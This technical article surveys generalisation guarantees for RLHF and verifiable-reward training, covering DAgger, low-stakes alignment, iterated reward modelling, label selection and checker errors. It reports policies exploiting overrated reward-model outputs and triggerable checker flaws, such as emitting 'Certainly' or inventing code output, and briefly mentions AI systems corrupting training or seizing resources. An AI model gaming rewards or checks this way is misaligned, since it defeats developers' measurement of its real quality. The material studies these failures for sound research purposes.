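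Ten such rounds can make a response 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start, while the allowance for error stays at 3ε in each round. A single update of the same size would need an allowance of 1,025ε. The smaller allowance requires ten rounds of labelling and a cap on how much a response's probability can grow in each round, which the usual KL penalty doesn't enforce.

### A guarantee about the average round

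Online learning deals with data that keep changing in response to what the learner does. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) is its best-known application to sequences of actions. The paper is about imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. The usual approach is to record the expert and fit a function from situations to actions. But after its first mistake, the program may face situations the expert never got into, for which it has no training data.

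Mistakes can therefore compound. Suppose a program continues an alternating sequence of zeros and ones by reading the previous digit, and gets the next digit wrong 0.1% of the time. If it always reads the correct previous digit, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 digits. If it reads its own output instead, one slip makes every later digit wrong until another slip reverses the error, and the average rises to 4.7 mistakes. In general, an error rate of ε in situations the expert encounters can lead to as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

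Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels where the program actually goes:

1. Record the expert and fit a policy to the recording.
2. Run that policy, and have the expert say what the right action would have been in each situation it reached.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier ones and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the policy that does best in validation.

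In one test, a policy learned to steer a kart on a track floating in space. Extra laps by the human expert didn't help ordinary imitation, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, a situation missing from the expert's recordings because the expert always jumped well before reaching one.

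The guarantee comes from a property called no regret. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the loss of policy π in the situations that round i's policy, πᵢ, encountered. A method has no regret if

(1/N) × the sum of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ (the lowest average loss of any single policy over the N rounds) + γ_N,

where γ_N tends to zero as the number of rounds N grows. (Regret here compares losses over time with the best fixed choice in hindsight, unlike the regret of a policy defined earlier.) Each term on the left is a policy's loss in its own situations, which is the quantity that ordinary supervised learning fails to control. At least one policy in the sequence does as well as the average, and so, in expectation, does a policy picked at random from the sequence.

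With finite samples, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because each round's data depend on the policy that earlier data produced. But each policy is fixed before its own sample is drawn, so the sample gives an unbiased estimate of that policy's loss regardless of earlier rounds. Kazuoki Azuma's extension of Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies. For losses between 0 and 1 and N rounds of m runs each, it adds √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the bound. With 100 rounds of 100 runs and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.024.

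The quality of the resulting policy also depends on whether its mistakes are reversible. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If a policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its total cost is at most uTε higher than the expert's. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

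### From imitation to reward models

The same argument covers reward models. In round i, the developer fits a reward model r̂ᵢ to all the labels so far, trains a policy against it, and has annotators label that policy's responses. The loss for the round is r̂ᵢ's average error on those responses. No-regret guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses each round's responses after seeing r̂ᵢ, so they also hold when the responses come from the trained policy, however strongly it favours responses that r̂ᵢ overrates.

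One classical method averages the predictions of all the candidate reward models, giving more weight to those with smaller past errors. For a convex loss between 0 and 1, its average regret after N rounds is at most √(ln|F|/(2N)). This is almost the same as the supervised margin, with rounds in place of examples. With a million candidates, the bound is 0.026 after 10,000 rounds, but 1.3 after four rounds, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. Ross and colleagues note that regret can shrink roughly as 1/N when the loss is strongly convex, but a neural network's loss isn't even convex in its parameters.

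A low average loss also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because it only shows that the scores were roughly right for the responses each policy produced. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a very low score to an excellent kind of response. Policies then stop producing it, so annotators stop seeing it, and the mistake adds nothing to the loss in any later round. In the chain of inequalities for regret, fresh labels support the step about the learned policy but not the step about the best one.

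DAgger avoids this problem because the expert names the right action in every situation. A rating of a mediocre response doesn't show what a better one would look like. A developer who relies on ratings or comparisons therefore has to make sure that annotators sometimes see responses that the current reward model scores low.

### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* describes situations in which a guarantee about the average is enough. It calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, the system may do badly for a while when the inputs change, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it before the total losses become large.

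Formally, the goal is for the total value over T decisions to be within a constant times ρk√T of what an aligned system (one that does what people want) would achieve. Here ρ is the largest difference in value that any one decision can make, assuming the system behaves ideally from then on. The latency k is the delay, in decisions, before a model trained on a piece of data is in use.

The argument first splits the total loss into a loss for each decision. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of giving output y at step t and behaving ideally afterwards. Let yₜ be the actual output and yₜ\* the aligned system's output. Behaving ideally after step t means giving yₜ₊₁\* at step t + 1 and continuing ideally, so Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁\*) = Uₜ(yₜ). The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total loss is the sum over all steps of Uₜ(yₜ\*) − Uₜ(yₜ). Online learning bounds sums of this kind. If the loss is convex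 and the aligned system is fixed, gradient descent keeps the sum within the target.

Suppose one decision is worth at most 1 unit and the latency is 100 decisions. Without its constant, the bound allows a shortfall of 100,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it allows 0.01 per decision. A customer-service assistant could meet these conditions, since a week of slightly worse answers does little harm and the next version can correct the problem.

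If a single decision can be catastrophic, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and the allowed shortfall is even larger. An agent with access to a company's only copy of its records could delete them in one step, and the label on that step would arrive too late to help. An average error rate of 0.01% over a million decisions still permits 100 errors. That is a good result if each error leads to a refund, but if one of them is irreversible, the average is a poor measure of the outcome. The average also gives no warning of failures on inputs that haven't come up yet.

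Retraining also requires that people still control the labels and the training. The low-stakes assumption therefore rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources. Christiano doesn't claim that real situations always meet this condition. He proposes splitting alignment into a low-stakes problem and the problem of avoiding catastrophes, and working on the low-stakes problem first because it is easier to define.

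Even in that part, the proof leaves two gaps. It needs a convex loss, and for neural networks Christiano argues only informally that whatever prevents gradient descent from finding the best network also limits the aligned system used for comparison. The proof also assumes a perfect objective. He says that finding a good enough one is probably the main difficulty, and that things could still go very wrong through thousands of small changes if people couldn't judge any of them correctly. The systematic labelling mistakes discussed earlier would have this effect, because they recur in the fresh labels every round.

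### Repeated labelling in practice

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) tested the timing of labels in video games and simulated robotics tasks. Agents did badly when all the labels came from the start of training. The paper compared this schedule with labeling throughout training, using the same number of labels for both, 700 for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each game. The difference in performance was therefore due to when the labels were collected.

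In the standard version of that method, labelling, reward modelling and policy training all ran at the same time. Labelling gradually slowed, so that when the agent had taken twice as many steps, it requested labels half as often. This gave the agent a usable reward model early on while leaving some labels for situations it reached later. The paper concludes that human feedback generally needs to be interleaved with reinforcement learning.

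With language models, labelling usually happens in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and main reward models of 70 million. In each round, the latest policy produced pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

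The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. This improvement occurred even though four rounds are far too few for the online bound above to guarantee anything.

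Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels:

- keep only the latest round's labels;
- take a sample from all rounds, with the same total size as one round;
- pool all the labels.

Pooling, which DAgger also uses, worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of its advantage came from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons. But the other two options also prevented the collapse, and they used no more comparisons than the first round did, so labels on the policy's own outputs were more useful than the same number of labels on the original model's outputs.

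The gains shrank after three rounds, and every method still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after four. In every round, the reward model's score distribution first moved closer to the gold score distribution, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. One would expect this if fresh labels correct the reward model only near the responses they cover.

Correcting the reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy that has already exploited it. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which leaves few different responses for further training to learn from. Starting from a blend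 of the earlier policies led to steady improvement but didn't fully match the results of restarting.

Reward models with 160 million parameters did better than those with 70 million, particularly when the researchers combined reward models from several rounds. All of these models are small, and the gold model's labels are perfectly consistent, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different with larger models and human annotators.

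### Choosing which outputs to label

A full round of labelling and training is expensive. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs a developer should label if they can afford only a few labels before the final optimisation. The developer starts with a cheap judge, collects labels, uses them to correct the judge, and trains the policy against the corrected judge r̂.

Their first theorem bounds the regret under the KL-penalised objective, calculated with the true reward and a penalty weight of 1/β. If D is the distribution of labelled outputs, then

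penalised regret ≤ (β/2) × W × (the variance of r̂ − r\* over D).

Every mixture of r̂ and the true reward r\*, from pure r̂ to pure r\*, has a best policy. W is the largest density ratio, relative to D, of any output under any of these policies.

For the proof, let the reward change from r̂ to r\* as t goes from 0 to 1, and let πₜ be the best policy for the reward at t. The penalised regret equals β times the integral over t of (1 − t) times the variance of r̂ − r\* over πₜ. By the change of measure, each variance is at most W times the variance over D. Since the integral of 1 − t is one half, the penalised regret is at most βW/2 times the variance over D.

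In the example of rare, overrated responses at β = 20, the error variance over the reference policy's responses is about 0.00225 and W is 957. The bound is therefore 21.5, while the actual penalised regret is about 1.3. Now suppose half of the labelled responses are good and half are bad, and the corrected judge has the same error variance over this new mixture. W is then at most 2, so the bound falls to 0.045.

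### The envelope

The developer can't calculate W in advance, because it depends on the unknown true reward. But suppose the true reward and the corrected judge both belong to a known set of reward functions that also contains every mixture of any two of its members. Each function has its own optimised policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues define the envelope distribution, which gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. This distribution minimises the largest density ratio that any of the policies could have.

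Suppose there are only two possible policies and three outputs. One policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The highest probabilities of A, B and C under either policy are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 1.7. The envelope therefore puts 47% of the labels on A, 47% on B and 6% on C, and no density ratio exceeds 1.7. If the labels came from the first policy instead, B would be 8 times as likely under the second policy as in the data.

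No distribution D can bring the largest value of (highest probability)/D below 1.7 here. The largest value is at least the ratio's average over D, and that average is the sum of the highest probabilities, 1.7. The envelope achieves 1.7 because its ratio is the same for every output. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov proved this result in 1987 for a problem in data compression.

To get a usable formula, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge are both close to the original judge. The difference from the original judge may vary by at most S between any two outputs, and its standard deviation over the outputs of the judge-optimised model may be at most M. If that model gives an output probability p, the highest probability it could have is

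p / ( p + (1 − p) exp(−βσ) ), where σ is the smaller of M/√(p(1 − p)) and S.

With β = 4, M = 1.5 and S = 3, an output with a probability of one in a million could rise to a probability of 0.14. A common output can reach almost 1, so a developer who samples from the envelope labels the rare output only about seven times less often. To sample from the envelope, the developer can draw outputs from the judge-optimised model and reject some of the common ones, or train a model with a bonus for rare outputs. Rejection is slow when βS is large, because it may discard nearly every draw. The developer must also choose M and S, and cannot, in general, check whether the true reward is as close to the judge as those values assume.

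### How many labels the envelope saves

The advantage over labelling the original model's outputs can be very large. Return to the case of bad outputs that come in many kinds, with K equally likely kinds and a probability ε that the original model produces a bad output. When the judge overrates every kind equally and optimisation is strong enough, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that:

- labels on the original model's outputs leave some kinds uncorrected until there are about (K/ε) log K of them;
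- labels from the envelope correct every kind after about K log K;
- no other choice of outputs can improve on K log K by more than a constant factor.

With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to correct all the kinds with at least 95% probability. But even with 71,000 labels on the original model's outputs, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 12 kinds are still uncorrected.

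The experiments had a similar result. When the eight labelled clinical notes came from the envelope instead of the original model, 1.0% of the trained policy's notes had three or more invented vital signs, instead of 19.8%. The separate quality rating rose slightly, to 0.658, instead of falling.

In the trivia test, 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced the error rate to 2.1%, while 256 labels on the original model's answers left it above 33%. For each question, either answer could become almost certain under some reward in the set, so right and wrong answers appear about equally often among those drawn from the envelope.

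An earlier version of the clinical experiment, run with older models, suggests a cause. With notes from the original model, the model that revised the judge's instructions corrected only the one disagreement it was shown. With notes from the envelope, it added penalties for invented findings to four parts of the instructions. In the first case, 17.4% of notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 0.2% in the second. This version had only one training run for each method.

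### Labels on the optimised model

Dandapanthula and colleagues use "on-policy" for labels on the model before optimisation. Their finding that on-policy labels fail therefore doesn't apply to labels on the trained policy's outputs, which are the usual choice in iterated RLHF. An appendix tests that option separately, by labelling outputs of the model optimised against the uncorrected judge:

| Source of the labelled outputs | Trivia errors after 256 labels | Draws needed to label every trivia answer | Notes with severe fabrications, out of 192 | Quality of notes |
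|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | More than 14,000 | 29 | 0.589 |
| Judge-optimised model | 4.8% | 1,055 | 1 | 0.680 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 | 4 | 0.666 |

The figures for notes come from a shorter training run than the 19.8% and 1.0% above. Most of the benefit came from labelling what optimisation produces, and in the clinical task the simple method did at least as well as the envelope. The difference in quality was within the margin of error, but notes from the simple method contained about one fewer unsupported claim on average. The two methods picked mostly the same notes to label (17 out of 24).

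Labels from the envelope work better than labels on the policy's own outputs when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation with four kinds of bad output, the judge gave them scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimised policy concentrated on the kind scored 8, so labels on its outputs corrected only that kind. Regret stayed above 3.4 however many of these labels were used, while 64 labels from the envelope brought it below 0.2. In iterated RLHF, the next round would presumably expose the kind scored 5, and the round after that the kind scored 3. After each of these rounds, the judge would be accurate on earlier policies' outputs but would still overrate something the next policy could exploit. The paper leaves repeated rounds to future work.

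These results come from simplified settings. The theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The researchers calculated the trivia policies from a formula instead of training them. In the clinical task, the same language model supplied the labels and rated the final notes.

### Reweighting the old labels

A developer who can't afford new labels can give more weight to the old ones whose responses resemble the current policy's. Ackermann and colleagues do this using the same change of measure that led to the coverage coefficient. If the labelled pairs came from the reference policy, each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' density ratios. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss then approximates the reward model that fits best on the current policy's responses.

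The number of comparisons needed can be very large. Their error bound multiplies every term by W, here the largest weight of any pair. With weights of up to 100, losses of up to 5, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, one of those terms alone is 4.3. Weights can also be much larger than 100. In the earlier example of 200-token responses, each response became about 17,000 times as likely, so a pair of them would have a weight of about 300 million.

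Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments and use a second adjustment to limit large values. The power alone turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The resulting loss is more stable but much closer to the unweighted loss.

Their procedure trains a policy, fits a new reward model to the reweighted labels, and continues training from the current policy, two or three times in all. It also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

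| Language model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The gains on chatbot instructions were smaller, at about three percentage points for both models tested. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model as labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

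It is less clear how much of this is due to the reweighting. In a separate comparison on Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method. The full method's further gain of 4.2 points over moving the reference point is uncertain, because the comparison used one random seed and win rates in the main experiment had standard deviations of about two to three points across seeds.

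Reweighting also requires knowing the probability that the original model gave to each labelled response, which rules out many datasets that combine outputs from several systems. More fundamentally, reweighting adds no information. It can help when the class of reward models is too small to be accurate everywhere, because the developer can then choose where the model is accurate. But if the dataset contains no bad responses, every reweighted version also contains none. In the earlier example of summaries that get worse after 100 words, no labelled summary is longer than that. However the developer weights them, the fitted line still slopes upwards, and only labels on longer summaries can correct it.

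## Does the guarantee return when the reward is a fixed checker?

If a program scores every response correctly, the supervised learning guarantee holds almost unchanged. The policy still changes which responses appear, but the program gives each new response its true reward. Only the prompts are a sample, and their distribution does not depend on the policy.

Developers train with a fixed checker when a computer can check the answer, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running a program's unit tests. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), became popular with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With a perfect checker, the reward error is zero on every response, so even a coverage coefficient of a billion does no harm.

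### Moving the randomness out of the policy

Hoeffding's inequality applies to fixed functions on examples from one distribution. It doesn't directly apply to a language model, which picks its words at random with probabilities that change during training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) addresses this with an existing technique, the Gumbel-max trick.

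At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The usual procedure turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token. The Gumbel-max trick instead draws a random number for each token from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token has the same probability of being picked as in the usual procedure.

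Suppose "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0, which makes "yes" 73% likely. If the random numbers added to these scores are 0.2 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, and the model writes "no". If training then raises the score of "yes" to 2, the same random numbers give totals of 2.2 and 1.5, and the model writes "yes". Training has changed the function that turns the random numbers into text, but not the distribution of the random numbers.

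A whole response is therefore a fixed function of the prompt, a list of random numbers and the policy. Each example is now a prompt and its list of random numbers, and neither depends on the policy. The supervised proof so works as before, with Hoeffding's inequality for each policy and a union bound over all of them.

The idea is older than language models. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013), which first appeared in 2000, tested every policy on the same "scenarios", each made up of a starting state and a list of random numbers. With a finite set of actions, the number of scenarios needed depends on the complexity of the policy class but not on that of the environment. The method requires a simulator that can run any policy on given random numbers. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) later derived bounds for a broader family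 of such problems and checked them in small simulations.

So a shift in the policy's distribution can break the guarantee only when nobody can look up the true reward of what the new policy produces.

### A bound that depends on the size of the update

Let m be the number of training prompts, n the number of responses sampled for each, and C the compressed size in bits of the update, meaning the difference between the trained model and the original. For rewards between 0 and 1, Zhu, Alur and Kang prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

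average reward on new prompts ≥ average reward on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

This is essentially the finite-class bound, because C bits can describe 2^C different updates, and the logarithm of 2^C is C ln 2. The term 2 ln C is needed because the size isn't fixed in advance, and the 1/√n accounts for the randomness of the responses.

To get a useful bound, they had to make the update tiny. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained "teachers" with LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. They then trained "students" to imitate the teachers while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. Each student's update takes up less than a kilobyte, yet the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The teacher's size doesn't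 loosen the student's bound, because the bound covers every update, however the developer found it.

They estimated each student's accuracy from 4,096 of the training prompts, with 64 responses to each, which adds 2.2 percentage points to the margin at 95% confidence. Putting their figures into the formula gives:

| Domain | Training prompts | Size of update in bits | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
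| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

This matches the reported result that the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so the students had learned something that carries over to new prompts. The compression is essential because the teachers' updates were on average 14,796 times larger, and at that size the margin in mathematics would be more than 1,000 points.

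A developer who only wants to know how good the model is can more easily test it on fresh prompts. Another theorem in the same paper would give a margin of 2.4 points with 4,096 prompts not used in training, regardless of the size of the update. Each training run also drew at most 12,800 prompts, so it left most of the prompts counted in m unused. The bound is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, but it establishes that a policy can be optimised on a sample of prompts and keep a supervised-style guarantee.

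### A theory of RLHF that assumes the true reward

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows that regret falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of prompts. It assumes that the true reward of every response is available during training, so the rate describes the error from sampling prompts and leaves out the error of a reward model.

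In their setting, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and training maximises the average reward on the n prompts minus a KL penalty. If there are enough prompts and their responses vary in every direction of the feature space, training can converge only to the exact true weights. A finite number of noisy human choices could never determine the weights exactly.

The paper's main theorem allows for features that the n training prompts don't cover, as long as the uncovered part of any response's features shrinks as 1/n. Regret, measured with the KL penalty included, then falls as n^(−1/2). Plain gradient ascent needs about n² steps to achieve this rate, or about 100 million steps for 10,000 prompts.

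If a developer replaces the true reward with a fitted one that has the wrong weights, the proof still works, but it shows that training finds the best policy for the wrong reward. Li and colleagues themselves warn that ignoring this kind of misspecification in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

### New prompts and changing environments

Even with a perfect checker, the guarantee covers only prompts from the training distribution. A developer who expects different prompts needs a sample of them that the checker can score. Zhu, Alur and Kang used such samples for all twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain. In nine, the lower bound on the trained model's accuracy was above the original model's accuracy. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on. After training on it, the lower bound for general knowledge was 25.9 points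 above the original model's accuracy.

The proof extends to tasks with several steps if the environment always responds the same way to the same actions, as when an agent runs code against fixed tests. It also covers random environments if their randomness can be written as noise that doesn't depend on the policy. The theorem doesn't cover live web services, because they can change between training and use.

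The guarantee also covers only how well performance on the training prompts carries over to new ones. A policy that solves 40% of the training prompts should solve about 40% of new ones, but a much better policy may exist.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

When the checker makes mistakes, the bound still holds, but it applies to how often new responses pass the check, not how often they are correct. These two rates differ by the checker's average error over the policy's own responses, which using more prompts doesn't reduce. The same quantity caused the problem with learned reward models.

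Many checks give evidence in only one direction. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing such a check is evidence that an answer is wrong, while passing shows only that the check found none of the faults it looks for. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2", while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. In one audit, an automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Even the proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the problem its author intended.

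Purely random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, whatever else is true of the answer. Then

pass rate = 0.1 + 0.7 × accuracy.

The policy with the highest pass rate is also the most accurate, and a policy within 2ε of the best pass rate is within 2ε/J of the best accuracy, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Here J is 0.7, so the accuracy gap is at most about 2.9ε. Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

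Mistakes that the policy can learn to trigger are much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a correct checker that they had altered to also accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the unaltered checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output, and its accuracy ended near zero. The outcome depended on how common the triggering behaviour was at the start of training and whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

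The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues halved this range by rejecting errors on one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained policy was worse. Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm than wrongly accepting them. A checker that rejected every answer in English mainly delayed learning, and one model responded by answering in Chinese.

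Errors that occur naturally in a checker can do less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small coding model once with the original tests for a public collection of programming tasks, about three per task, and once with about 105 per task. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without a matching gain in ability, and about half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs. But on new tasks, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the tests. The study used 400 training steps and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out exploitation by larger models or in longer runs.

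Wrong answer keys caused a larger loss. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 questions from a widely used collection of database-query tasks and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected version gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so its errors don't average out as random noise would.

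### Two kinds of coverage

A perfect checker makes coverage of the labelled data irrelevant, but training can still fail because the policy stops producing good answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse. The paper defines "response coverage" as the average number of responses one would have to draw from a policy to see a best one, so lower is better. A policy that gives a best answer one time in six has a response coverage of 6. Unlike the coverage coefficient, response coverage does not depend on labelled data or reward-model error.

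They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most reinforcement learning of language models, with exact rewards and no sampling noise. For any small target ε, they construct a problem with one prompt where the original model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Before REINFORCE gets within ε of the highest reward, the probability of a best answer becomes exponentially small, of order exp(−c/√ε) for some constant c, even though the average reward rises throughout. Recovering then takes exponentially many steps, whereas best-of-17 sampling from the original model would find a best answer at least 95% of the time.

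As in the earlier example of the mediocre answer, the cause is that the push towards each response is its probability times its advantage. This can even make the best answer less likely. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 with probability 15%, a good one worth 0.9 with probability 70%, and the best one, worth 1, with probability 15%. The average reward is 0.78, so the push is 0.084 for the good answer and 0.033 for the best. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.80, but the probability of the best answer falls to 14.8%.

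More labels can't solve this, because every response the policy samples already gets its true reward. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't solve it either, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy get within ε of the highest reward also allows the probability of the best answer to fall nearly to zero during training.

Huang and colleagues propose a strong penalty whose reference policy is reset to the latest policy after each round. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds weights each of the original model's responses by exp(tηr), where r is the reward and 1/η is the penalty's weight. The best answers then never become less likely, and the policy falls short of the highest reward by at most ln(C₀)/(ηt), where C₀ is the original model's response coverage. With C₀ = 6 and η = 1, the shortfall is below 0.01 after 180 rounds. Huang and colleagues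 also prove that versions of the common algorithms PPO and GRPO with such resets avoid the collapse when rewards are linear in known features.

With a learned reward model, the same resets remove the protection that a fixed reference policy gives. Each round's policy stays close to the previous one, but nothing limits the total distance from the starting policy. In the example of rare, overrated responses, 20 rounds with η = 1 give the same policy as a single optimisation at β = 20, and 95.7% of its responses are bad.
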